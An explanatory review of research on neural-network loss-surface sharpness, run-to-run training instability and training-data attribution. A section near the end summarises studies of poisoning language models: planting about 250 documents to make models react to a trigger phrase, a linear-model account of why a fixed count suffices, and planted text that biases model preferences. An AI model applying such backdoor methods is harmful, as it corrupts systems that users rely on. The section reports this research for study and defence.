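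Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that training drives networks to this limit. They used gradient descent on the whole training set at once and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest Hessian eigenvalue. It rose to about 2/α, then stayed there or slightly above. The training loss began to jump up and down from step to step but kept falling in the long run. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, the sharpness immediately started rising again until it reached the new limit.

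If the loss were exactly quadratic, training would diverge at this point. Alex Damian and others argue that it doesn't because of a feedback loop, in which the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions of the loss surface. With stochastic gradient descent, the sharpness does not settle at a fixed value, but large steps and small batches keep it lower.

With an ordinary learning rate, then, the data has little effect on the final sharpness, because the cap 2/α is the same for every dataset. To measure the data's effect, researchers approximate gradient flow, the path gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps. When Cohen and colleagues did this for VGG, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Ordinary gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 to stay stable at that peak.

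With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness falls again at the end of training. In a two-class problem, each example's contribution to the curvature contains the factor q(1 − q), where q is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, and this factor approaches 0 as q approaches 1. The same factor can also increase the sharpness. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves, for a tiny network and certain starting weights, that the sharpness increases at every step until it exceeds 2/α. This happens because the outputs for some examples move closer to the decision boundary, where q(1 − q) is largest.

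### Sharper peaks on larger datasets

Cohen and colleagues used gradient flow to train a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. Sharpness rose more on the larger subsets. It also rose more in deeper networks and in narrower ones.

Lowell (2022), in *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape*, measured this effect by training AlexNets, a convolutional design from 2012, on subsets of CIFAR-10. At every step he measured the largest eigenvalue λ and set the learning rate to the smaller of 0.5/λ and 0.001, so it never exceeded a quarter of the stability limit. With rectified linear units, the peak curvature rose linearly with the number of training images n, and a straight line accounted for 99.91% of its variation.

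In networks with tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, the curvature jumped to about 30,000 one step after training began, whatever the size of the dataset. This spike hid any later peak on small datasets, but a second peak appeared on larger ones. The second peak also grew linearly with n, but more slowly.

Lowell then returned the ReLU networks to their weights at peak curvature and plotted the loss as he moved those weights by up to 0.003 in either direction along the steepest eigenvector. As n grew, the valley narrowed towards a vertical cusp, like the graph of √|x| at zero. He concluded that as n goes to infinity, a singularity forms, a point with arbitrarily large gradients arbitrarily close to it.

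Only a few directions are this steep. In Lowell's runs at ordinary learning rates on all ten classes, nine eigenvalues came close to the stability limit. With fewer classes, the count was also one less than the number of classes. Steps along those directions hardly lowered the loss on average, and sometimes raised it. Nearly all the reduction in loss came from steps along the other, much flatter directions.

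Lowell and Kastner traced the rise in sharpness to increasing alignment between a network's layers. Each layer stretches some directions of its input more than others. At the start of training, the directions one layer stretches most are largely unrelated to those the next layer stretches most. Training aligns them, so a small change near the input grows from layer to layer. When Lowell and Kastner split the sharpness into factors, the alignment factor rose by as much as 29 times during training, while no other factor rose more than fourfold.

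On image, heart-rhythm and text data, peak alignment grew as a power of the dataset size n, with exponents between 0.20 and 0.67, so doubling the dataset raised it by 15 to 59%. Alignment is only one factor of the sharpness, so these exponents do not contradict linear growth in the sharpness as a whole. The networks were also different, and the largest training set had 7,500 examples. Despite the paper's title, the evidence for a cause is indirect. Lowell and Kastner calculated how low the sharpness would have stayed if alignment had not grown, but they did not train a network while preventing that growth.

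### Why a larger dataset can be harder to fit

Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, explain the dependence on n with a linear network that has a single neuron in each of its D layers. They define the difficulty Q of a dataset as follows. The matrix of inputs has singular values σᵢ, and dᵢ is the component of the targets along the matching direction. Then Q is the sum of dᵢ²/σᵢ². It is large when the targets depend on directions in which the inputs hardly vary. If the layers are balanced, meaning that they have equal norms, the sharpness at a minimum is close to

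σ₁² Q^((D − 1)/D) / n

for datasets of practical size, where σ₁ is the largest singular value. Yoo and colleagues calculated these averages for random sets of cat and dog photographs from CIFAR-10:

| Images, n | Difficulty, Q | Predicted sharpness, two layers | Predicted sharpness, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 365 | 231 |
| 300 | 1.70 | 1,017 | 1,193 |
| 1,000 | 44.4 | 5,243 | 16,391 |

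For two layers, ten times as many images give 14 times the sharpness, slightly more than proportional growth.

The formula also works fairly well for wider networks. Yoo and colleagues trained five-layer linear networks, 2,048 neurons wide, on different random sets of 300 images, and the predicted and measured sharpness had a correlation of 0.99. For four-layer tanh networks trained on 100 photographs of house numbers, the correlation was 0.81. Each comparison used a fixed n, so the predicted sharpness varied only because the datasets contained different examples.

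Q is the squared length of the minimum-norm solution in linear regression. In the two-weight model, the relabelling that moves the solution from (1, 1) to (−1, 3) raises Q from 2 to 10. In a balanced two-layer version of the model, the same relabelling increases the sharpness by about a third.

This reading also suggests that the growth in the table will stop. In the Gaussian regression with d = 100 and noisy labels, the expected squared length of the solution is 0.76 at n = 50, 25.5 at n = 98 and 1.25 at n = 200. It peaks at the interpolation threshold, as the test error does. The CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, so all the datasets in the table are on the rising side of that peak. A non-linear network can fit far more examples than a linear one, which might be why Lowell's AlexNets showed no such turning point.

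### The same weights on a smaller sample

If the weights stay fixed, sharpness instead falls as the sample grows. Granziol (2020), in *Curvature is Key*, compared the Hessian of the loss on a full training set with the Hessian on a random subsample. For a VGG-16 at the end of training on CIFAR-100, the largest eigenvalue was about 11 on all 50,000 images and about 80 on a batch of 128.

His analysis treats the subsample's Hessian as the full Hessian plus a random matrix. If the subsample has b of the n examples, each entry of the random matrix has variance σ²(1/b − 1/n), where σ² is the variance of a Hessian entry across examples. Let s² = pσ²(1/b − 1/n). If an eigenvalue λ of the full Hessian is greater than s, it becomes λ + s²/λ in the subsample. Otherwise it can't be distinguished from the noise, and the subsample's largest eigenvalue is about 2s.

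The first case can at most double an eigenvalue. In the VGG-16, the largest eigenvalue rose sevenfold and still stood apart from the many small ones. Neither case describes this well. Granziol got a better fit from a second model, in which the noise multiplies the curvature instead of adding to it. Both models came within one standard deviation of the measurements during training, but the measurements varied a lot from batch to batch.

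At given weights, subsamples are on average at least as sharp as the full dataset, and this can be shown without random-matrix theory. The full Hessian is the average of the Hessians of all subsamples of a given size. In the direction where the full surface curves most, the subsamples' curvatures therefore average to λ, the full Hessian's largest eigenvalue. Each subsample's largest eigenvalue is at least its curvature in that direction, so these eigenvalues average at least λ. For example, with squared error, two perpendicular inputs of length 1 each give a curvature of 2 in their own direction, but averaging their losses gives a curvature of only 1 in both directions.

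### A fixed point and a moving path

Adding random examples at fixed weights lowers the sharpness on average, so the growth that Lowell measured must come from the weights, because training on more images led the network through different, sharper regions. The theorems show that the surface at given weights settles as n grows, but they do not show that training on different datasets passes through the same weights.

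Both results can therefore be true, but the experiments cast doubt on the theorems' assumption that curvature has a limit independent of n. If the relevant curvature grows in proportion to n, the curvature term in the 1/n bound does not shrink as n grows.

A true singularity, as Lowell defines it, cannot form. He grants that the gradient of a finite network on a finite dataset is finite and treats the singularity as the limit of infinite data. However, if the weights and inputs are bounded, the gradient of each example's loss has an upper limit that does not depend on the number of examples. The average of these gradients cannot exceed that limit, so the limit also holds for the population loss. The weights in Lowell's experiments stayed bounded, as their norm increased by much less than 1%. The cusp must therefore have a rounded tip, and the linear growth must eventually level off. Worst-case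 limits for deep networks are so large, though, that this could happen only with datasets far larger than any in use.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, provide direct evidence that the loss surface of a small dataset already contains the sharp regions. They trained networks on between 0.1% and 100% of MNIST and other image collections, then measured the basins around all the solutions on the same surfaces. On the small dataset's surface, the solutions from larger datasets also had low loss, but their basins were much smaller than that of the solution that training on the small dataset found. The sharper solutions were also more accurate on test images. A fully connected network trained on all of MNIST got 97.7% of them right, compared with 67.5% for one trained on 0.1%.

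Fan and colleagues measured a basin by moving the weights in 500 random directions and recording how far they could go before the loss passed 0.1. In image classification, the largest of these distances fell as a power of the number of training images, with exponents between −0.09 and −0.37. For a fully connected network on MNIST, increasing the number of images a thousandfold shortened this distance by a factor of about 3.6. Because volume scales as the distance raised to the number of weights, the same change would shrink the basin's volume by a factor of about 10⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ in a network with 100,000 weights.

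In a quadratic bowl, the distance to a given loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature, so a 3.6-fold decrease in distance corresponds to a 13-fold increase in curvature. This is far less than the thousandfold increase expected if curvature grew in proportion to n. The two figures describe different things because the 13-fold increase comes from random directions, which mostly miss the few steepest ones, whose curvature Lowell tracked.

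A solution's basin almost always shrank when the dataset grew, and it often vanished once the dataset included examples the network had not been trained on. This is partly a matter of definition, because a basin has no volume once the average loss at its centre exceeds 0.1. A network that fits 60 images perfectly but has a loss of 1 on new ones crosses that threshold when seven new images are added. The result still matters for frozen weights because it shows how quickly a network that fits a small dataset perfectly can stop fitting it as the dataset grows.

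Mislabelled examples had a stronger effect than correct ones. Adding mislabelled images equal to about 3% of the original dataset was enough to make training end in a noticeably smaller basin. The general pattern did not hold for arithmetic modulo 97 or for separating the arms of a spiral, where basin size followed no power law and varied as much between random seeds as between dataset sizes. A basin could even grow as examples were added, if they restored a class imbalance on which the network had trained.

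### Mixed labels at a fixed dataset size

The number of examples and their arrangement usually change together. Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, separated the two by using 512 points in every dataset and changing only how the labels were mixed. They scattered the points at random over a square and gave one label to half of them and a second label to the rest. They then repeatedly swapped the labels of two points, favouring swaps that made neighbours agree. The more strongly they favoured agreement, the more the labels formed large patches instead of staying intermingled. They used 18 settings for the strength of this preference, with 60 datasets for each.

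They measure complexity as the share of a point's nearest neighbours that have the other label, averaged over all points and over neighbourhoods of 1 to 22 points. They divide this average by the share expected from random labels, so the measure is 1 for random mixing and close to 0 for well-separated classes.

They trained a tanh network with two hidden layers and 2,545 weights ten times on each dataset, starting from different weights each time and stopping as soon as it classified every point correctly. They then examined the loss surface at increasing distances r from each solution, where r is the root-mean-square change per weight. At r = 1, a typical weight has changed by about 1.

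At each distance they calculated the local entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of low-loss weights, divided by the number of weights. Rather than set a sharp threshold for "low", they gave each point on the sphere of radius r a weight of exp(−100L), where L includes a small penalty on large weights. A network with a loss of 0.05 therefore counts about 150 times as much as one with a loss of 0.10. Since the surface area of the sphere is the same for every dataset, they left it out, and the remaining quantity is

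φ(r) = (1/p) log [average of exp(−100L) over the sphere]

Random sampling would almost never hit the few directions that dominate this average. Bae and Jeong started with two pools of 512 directions and introduced the loss weighting in small stages. Along the way, they replaced poor directions with copies of good ones and randomly perturbed all of them. They checked the method on a single-layer network for which statistical physics predicts the answer in the limit of infinitely many weights. The estimates approached the prediction as the number of weights rose from 40 to 320.

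Local entropy fell faster for more mixed labels, mostly because of differences close to the solution. Further out, it declined slowly and at nearly the same rate for every dataset. At distance r = 1, networks classified an average of about 93% of the training points correctly when the labels were well ordered, but only 59.8% when they were most mixed. These averages give more weight to networks with lower loss, so even the better networks at that distance did little better than guessing on the most mixed labels.

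The same pattern appeared on MNIST images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. As Bae and Jeong flipped more of the labels in an odd-versus-even task, with the images unchanged, local entropy dropped more steeply and at a shorter distance from the solution. With the most label noise, the low-loss volume grew again over a middle range of distances before resuming its decline.

They also compared 12 pairs of digits, chosen to cover the full range of complexity among the 45 possible pairs. Telling 0 from 1 was the simplest task, and training accuracy at r = 1 was 97.9%. For 4 and 9, which look more alike, it was 89.3%. Several pairs in the middle of the range overlapped or swapped places, so the complexity measure predicts the extremes better than the middle. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with flipped labels because the images changed along with the labels.

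The Hessian at the solution cannot account for these curves. In a quadratic bowl, the loss in any direction rises as r², so its slope divided by r is constant. As r increases, the flattest directions get more weight, so the average of slope divided by r can only fall or stay the same. In the experiments it first rose and then fell, so the surface steepens with distance in ways that cannot be predicted from the curvature at the solution. Training had stopped before reaching an exact minimum, so a leftover slope might have distorted the result. In a separate check that combined opposite directions to cancel this slope, the loss still rose earlier and by more under random labels.

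Bae and Jeong hypothesize that every example limits how far the weights can move in some directions, and that in a mixed dataset many of these limits take effect at nearly the same distance. Their experiments show that n, p and class balance do not determine the shape of the surface. The networks were small and had one type of architecture. Each solution was tested on the dataset it was trained on, so the experiments do not show what happens to a trained network when the labels change.

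### Choosing which examples to keep

Data selection changes both how many examples a network trains on and what kind they are. In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) ranked training images by their Shapley value, an estimate of how much each image contributes to accuracy. They trained one network on a small set of the most valuable images and another on a larger set of the least valuable, choosing the sizes so that both networks reached the same accuracy.

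The network trained on the smaller, more valuable set was sharper in all four comparisons. Liu and colleagues measured sharpness as the rise in test loss under the most harmful small weight change they could find. On CIFAR-10, sharpness was 0.0591 for the valuable images and 0.0410 for the others, a difference of 44%. The difference was about 10% on TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 with a transformer, and 20% on photographs of faces.

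This comparison differs in almost every respect from the one that found sharper solutions with larger datasets, which may explain the apparent conflict. Fan and colleagues added images of the same kind and measured the training loss. In the selection experiment, the smaller set contained different images, which Liu and colleagues describe as easy and representative. That experiment measured the test loss, which has a slope at the trained weights that adds to the measured rise. The networks trained on the valuable images were also more overconfident, and larger outputs make the loss on misclassified images steeper. A fairer test of the effect of selection would compare valuable images with the same number of randomly chosen ones.

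### How the surroundings of a solution respond to new data

All these studies compare networks trained on different datasets. A susceptibility instead measures how the loss surface around a single trained network would respond to a slight shift in the data. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced susceptibilities for small language models, borrowing the idea from physics, where a susceptibility describes, for instance, how strongly a material magnetises in a weak field.

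The method replaces the single solution w* with a cloud of nearby weights. The density of the cloud at w is proportional to exp(−cL(w)) times a Gaussian centred on w*, where a larger constant c favours low loss more strongly. For any quantity φ that depends on the weights, such as the loss on some other dataset, ⟨φ⟩ is its average over the cloud. If a new example with loss ℓ makes up a small share h of the data, the loss at w changes by h(ℓ − L), which is the difference that appears in the one-example increment. The cloud shifts towards weights at which the new example does better than average, and the response is

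d⟨φ⟩/dh = −c Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The covariance is over the original cloud, so calculating it requires no retraining. *Patterning* (2026) samples the cloud with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise.

If the surface is quadratic and the Gaussian is very wide, the covariance matrix of the cloud is H⁻¹/c. The response is then −∇φᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the new example's gradient at w*. This is the shift formula applied to φ. A narrower Gaussian adds a constant to every eigenvalue of H, just as damping does. But the covariance does not require a quadratic surface or an invertible Hessian, so it is also well defined for networks with many flat directions.

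*Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the formula to reward models, which score language models' answers. It calculates a covariance for each training pair and uses the results to reweight the pairs before retraining, to try to remove a bias. In the physical sciences, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes φ to be the loss on a chosen dataset and also estimates the response at data distributions some way from the original.

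Re-estimating the response in this way matters because a susceptibility, being a derivative, describes only small shifts. In the three-layer model with output w³, one cannot tell from the susceptibility at a target of 1 that the minimum disappears when the target falls to about 0.77.

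## Experiments that retrain a network after changing a few examples

A susceptibility predicts how a trained network would respond to a slight shift in its data. To measure the response directly, researchers train one network on the original dataset and another after removing, adding or relabelling a few examples, then compare their predictions. The main pitfall is that two networks trained on identical data also give different predictions, because training usually starts from random weights, shuffles the data and alters images at random, and arithmetic on a graphics processor can vary slightly between runs.

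Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured this variation by training a 14-layer image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10 for each source of randomness. When all the sources varied together, accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.26 percentage points. Yet pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 10.7% of the test images. Changing only the order of the training data produced 10.6% disagreement, and changing only the initial weights produced 10.7%.

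If a researcher removes one photograph and retrains a network once, a tenth of its predictions might change, but about as many would change after retraining on the full dataset. To isolate the photograph's effect, the researcher has to train several networks with the photograph and several without it, then compare the average results. With K runs on each dataset and a standard deviation in accuracy of s between runs, the difference between the averages has a standard error of s√(2/K). If s is 0.26 percentage points, detecting a change of 0.1 points at two standard errors takes about 54 runs on each dataset. The algorithmic stability bound for stochastic gradient descent also applies only to an average over runs.

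### One bit in one weight

Using the same random seed for both runs does not solve the problem. Summers and Dinneen trained networks with identical seeds and deterministic arithmetic, but changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. In one pair, the accuracies were 10 percentage points apart after three passes through the data, though both ended near 90%. Across 100 such runs, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, about as many as when every source of randomness varied.

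Removing an example changes the weights by much more than one bit at the first training step that would have used it. Two runs with the same seed, one with the example and one without, should therefore disagree about as much as two unrelated runs, no matter which example is removed.

This instability requires at least one hidden layer. In linear classifiers, whose loss is convex, the one-bit change altered no test predictions. The effect was also small on handwritten digits, an easy task, where the one-bit change led to 0.30% disagreement, compared with 0.56% when everything varied. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the figures were 20.6% and 20.7%. Averaging the predictions of several networks greatly reduces disagreement. Two averages of ten networks disagreed with each other on 2.9% of CIFAR-10 test images, and two averages of 20 networks disagreed on 2.0%.

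### The loss barrier between two runs

Disagreement shows that two runs learned different functions, but not whether they ended in different basins. To test that, researchers compute the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights, w₁ and w₂. The height of the loss barrier is the most by which the loss on this line exceeds a linear interpolation between its values at the ends:

barrier = max over a from 0 to 1 of [L(aw₁ + (1 − a)w₂) − aL(w₁) − (1 − a)L(w₂)]

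*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) calls two networks linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero. Its researchers copy a partly trained network, train the copies with different data orders and image alterations, and measure the barrier between the results. According to *Model Merging* (2026), standard image classifiers become stable early in training, after which these differences in order and alteration no longer lead the copies to different linearly connected regions.

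A barrier can exist between networks that compute the same function. If a network outputs w₁w₂x, where w₁ and w₂ are now single weights, then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit the target 1 at x = 1. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the squared error is 1, so the barrier is 1. Networks with no barrier between them can also give very different predictions. The linear two-weight model has a convex loss, so no two points have a barrier between them, yet the weights (1, 1) and (−1, 3) predict 1 and −1 at the input (1, 0). The test also covers only straight paths, and curved paths may connect most minima.

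In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) used the barrier to find when training is most sensitive. They trained a 20-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, copied it at some point, slightly changed the copy's weights and trained both networks on exactly the same batches. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a large barrier at the end. Once training was 0.5% complete, equally small changes had much less effect. After the halfway point, only changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights produced any barrier.

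Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other's did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned different functions, although a better matching method might find an alignment. Larger batches, wider and shallower networks, and a longer warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) made training more stable. But changing the initial weights led to barriers even in a wide, shallow network with a long warm-up.

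Summers and Dinneen did not find the beginning of training especially sensitive. When they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes through the data, accuracy varied almost as much between runs as when they introduced it from the start. Kwok and colleagues probably got a different result because they changed the weights only once, whereas a new random seed adds new differences at every later step. Changing the dataset is more like changing the seed, because a missing example affects every pass.

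### Removing images until a prediction flips

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, dealt with run-to-run variation by brute force. They trained 300,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. At 17 seconds per network, this would take one processor about 59 days. For each test image they recorded the margin, which is a network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They then fitted a linear formula, the datamodel:

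margin ≈ θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over all images i in the training set

The coefficient θᵢ estimates how much image i raises the margin when it is in the training set. For new random halves of the data, the sum of the coefficients of the included images had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the margin averaged over 100 networks trained on each half. The margin varies erratically between individual runs, but its average is nearly a sum of separate effects from each training image.

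Ilyas and colleagues also used the coefficients to choose which training images to remove to make a prediction fail. For each of 300 random test images, they removed the training images with the largest coefficients, retrained several networks and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin below zero. For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer training images (0.5% of the training set) was enough, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as under 200. For 20% of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Further retraining confirmed the misclassification for more than 90% of the 300 test images. The removal counts are upper limits, because a smaller set might also have worked.

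Each set of removed images was chosen for one test image, so the result does not mean that removing a single set of 250 would make half of all predictions wrong. Removing images at random does far less harm. The networks trained on half the data, with 25,000 images missing, still reached about 90% accuracy. The images with the largest coefficients tend to look like the test image, so removing them takes away most of the evidence about that kind of picture.

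Relabelling training images does more damage than removing them, because it takes away support for the correct class and also adds support for a wrong one. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, mislabelling 35 chosen training images was enough to flip the prediction.

### Influence functions and why they lose accuracy

Training hundreds of thousands of networks is impractical for large models, so researchers try to predict the effect of a change from a single run. An influence function is the shift formula applied to a prediction. Removing example i moves the minimum by about H⁻¹gᵢ/n, so the loss on a test example with gradient g_test changes by about

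g_testᵀH⁻¹gᵢ / n

The same calculation works for any output that has a gradient. In the two-weight relabelling, it correctly predicts the change of −2 in the output at (1, 0).

The formula requires an invertible Hessian, which deep networks lack, and damping the Hessian to make it invertible changes what the formula predicts. Citing work by Juhan Bae and others, *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) explains that practical calculations can estimate how a network would respond if it were held close to its current state, rather than how it would turn out after retraining. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers rarely train neural networks to convergence, so the final weights are usually not at a true minimum.

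Run-to-run variation adds error that no knowledge of the data can remove. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a prediction into the squared gap between the prediction and the average over runs, and the variance of the runs around that average. A better attribution method reduces only the gap. *f-INE* (2025) reports that attribution scores from influence functions and two related methods, TracIn and TRAK, were also inconsistent when only the order of the training data changed.

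In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose predicting how the whole distribution of outputs across training runs depends on the dataset. An example can make training results much more variable without changing their average, so comparing averages would miss this effect.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

Another repair replaces H⁻¹ with the effect of the actual training steps. Consider gradient descent with learning rate α on a quadratic surface, and look along one eigenvector with curvature λ. Removing example i changes every update by αgᵢ/n, where gᵢ is now the gradient's component in that direction. Each later step multiplies the accumulated change by 1 − αλ. After T steps the total is

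(gᵢ / nλ) [1 − (1 − αλ)ᵀ]

where the superscript T is the number of steps. If λ is positive and the steps are small enough to be stable, the bracket approaches 1 with long training, which gives the shift formula again. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that influence functions emerge as a limit of this step-by-step calculation without assuming a convex loss. If λ is zero, the total is αTgᵢ/n, so a flat direction no longer causes a division by zero. In the two-weight model, 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 produce only 0.25% of the shift along the valley. Retraining from the old weights would have to continue far longer before the prediction at (1, 0) changed much.

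Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, does the calculation for real training runs. It gives every training example an adjustable importance, initially 1, and works backwards through each training step to find the derivative of the final test loss with respect to each importance. It predicts the loss after removing a set of examples by subtracting their derivatives from the original loss. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that a single backward calculation is therefore enough to predict the effect of removing any set of examples.

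To eliminate run-to-run variation, Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the initial weights and the data order, then predicted how that specific network would have turned out with different data. They retrained it many times, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the examples. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

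The method's accuracy fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, because a derivative describes only small changes. For each test example, the method also takes three to five times as much compute as training. It works only if the result of training varies smoothly with the importance of each example, which many standard training procedures do not ensure. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting the calculation after a few hundred training steps often fixes this. That fits the finding that training is most sensitive at the very beginning, but starting late leaves out the influence of the earliest data.

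### Attribution in language models

Longer training runs are harder for MAGIC to handle. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to small language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. For a model with 86 million weights, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with every training step traced back. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the derivative's size kept the scores finite, but their rank correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2, which is close to chance with 12 retrained models per seed.

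The method worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million weights, attributed only the next 100 steps, and got correlations between 0.86 and 0.99. In the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when they extended the stretch to 400 steps, although they also changed the batch size. For related methods, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) finds that the learning rate and the length of the run affect only the part of the error that comes from the algorithm. The paper corrects the main error, which has a different source, with a version of influence for AdamW, a common optimiser.

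Even accurate scores for individual blocks of text applied only to the run that produced them. Rankings of the same blocks correlated at most 0.09 between runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. However, the same kinds of text mattered most across runs. Worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were equally common among the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks, at two to three times their rate in the data overall.

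Lee and colleagues then deleted one kind of text at a time and continued training with three seeds. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletions of the same size. Without the arithmetic facts, it solved 126. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so some of their effect may come from the format rather than the arithmetic.

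Scoring documents one at a time can fail when several documents state the same fact, because removing any one of them may change nothing even though removing all of them erases the fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained models on invented facts, so the researchers knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, the attribution method TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them.

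Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore counts for only a hundredth as much as it would without that factor, even if it contains the fact in question. They removed the factor by replacing log p with the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. They tested this change on an existing benchmark of real facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining with eight seeds. With TRAK's rankings, accuracy fell by 40%, compared with 8% before the change. With rankings from EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, it fell by 46% instead of 30% when they also scored each document by only its ten most influential tokens.

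Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores by training pairs of models, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical construction or fact. On average, sentences with high scores were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. The models in each pair were trained on data in different orders, so some differences on single test sentences may come from run-to-run variation. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding or removing documents about a fact has a consistent effect on whether a model learns it, but that some models learn a fact without those documents and others fail to learn it with them.

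*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studied 18 training runs of the Pythia language models and found that literature had more influence early in training and scientific and technical text had more later. The paper measures influence by how far an example moves the weights towards their final values, so the result does not show what would happen if a model were trained without that text.

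### Counting changed examples or percentages

A small, fixed number of examples can change a language model's behavior even as the dataset grows, although the one-example increment shrinks as 1/n. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, using three seeds per setting. They planted a fixed number of documents in the training data, meant to change the models' output only in response to a particular phrase. This worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a 22-fold difference that had little effect on the outcome.

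A small linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose a third input is 0 in all ordinary examples, and planted examples set it to 1 and the other inputs to 0. Ordinary examples then have no gradient with respect to its weight, w₃. If training uses one example per step with learning rate α, each planted example closes a fraction 2α of the gap between w₃ and the planted target, so (1 − 2α)ᵏ of the gap remains after k planted examples. For α = 0.01 and k = 100, this is 13%, whether the dataset has a thousand ordinary examples or a billion. Only the planted examples make the loss surface curve along w₃.

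The percentage of planted examples matters if ordinary examples change the same weight in a different direction. Suppose n ordinary examples have target 0, k planted ones have target 1, and all have the same input. The best prediction is then k/(n + k), which is the planted share. Language models lie somewhere between this case and one where ordinary examples don't affect the weight, because rare phrases share weights with ordinary text. Souly and colleagues found that further training on ordinary text gradually weakened a planted behaviour.

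Average performance depends on the percentage of training data that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of a language model's training data and measured its loss on clean text. If the loss is smooth and has positive curvature in every direction at its minimum, the shift formula predicts that the weights move in proportion to ε. The clean loss then rises in proportion to ε², so doubling the corrupted share quadruples the increase. In their experiments, the increase instead followed a non-integer power of ε that changed with model size and training time.

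Halder and colleagues hypothesize that the loss is nearly flat along many directions in weight space, and that the limited length of training determines how far the weights move along them. The factor 1 − (1 − αλ)ᵀ from the step-by-step calculation would describe this effect. Their finding is compatible with that of Souly and colleagues, because a model's response to one rare phrase can change completely while its average loss barely changes.

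In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted text made models favour one of two named alternatives. When the planted text made up the same percentage of the training tokens, the shift was roughly the same for models of different sizes. This does not show whether a fixed number of planted documents would also have had the same effect at every size. After further training to follow instructions, the smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%.

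## Experiments that fine-tune a trained model on a small new dataset

Retraining a large network from scratch is expensive, so developers usually fine-tune it on a new dataset, which is often thousands of times smaller than the original. The new dataset has its own loss surface, and moving downhill on it takes the weights away from the low point of the old surface. If this raises the loss on the old data, researchers call it forgetting.

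### Forgetting as a climb on the old surface

Let H be the Hessian of the old loss at the trained weights and Δ the total change that fine-tuning makes to them. After long training the old gradient is close to zero, so the old loss rises by about

½ΔᵀHΔ

A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along a direction with curvature 100, but by only 0.00005 along a direction with curvature 0.01. Fine-tuning can therefore change the weights a lot along flat directions without much forgetting, while a small change along a steep direction may ruin the model.

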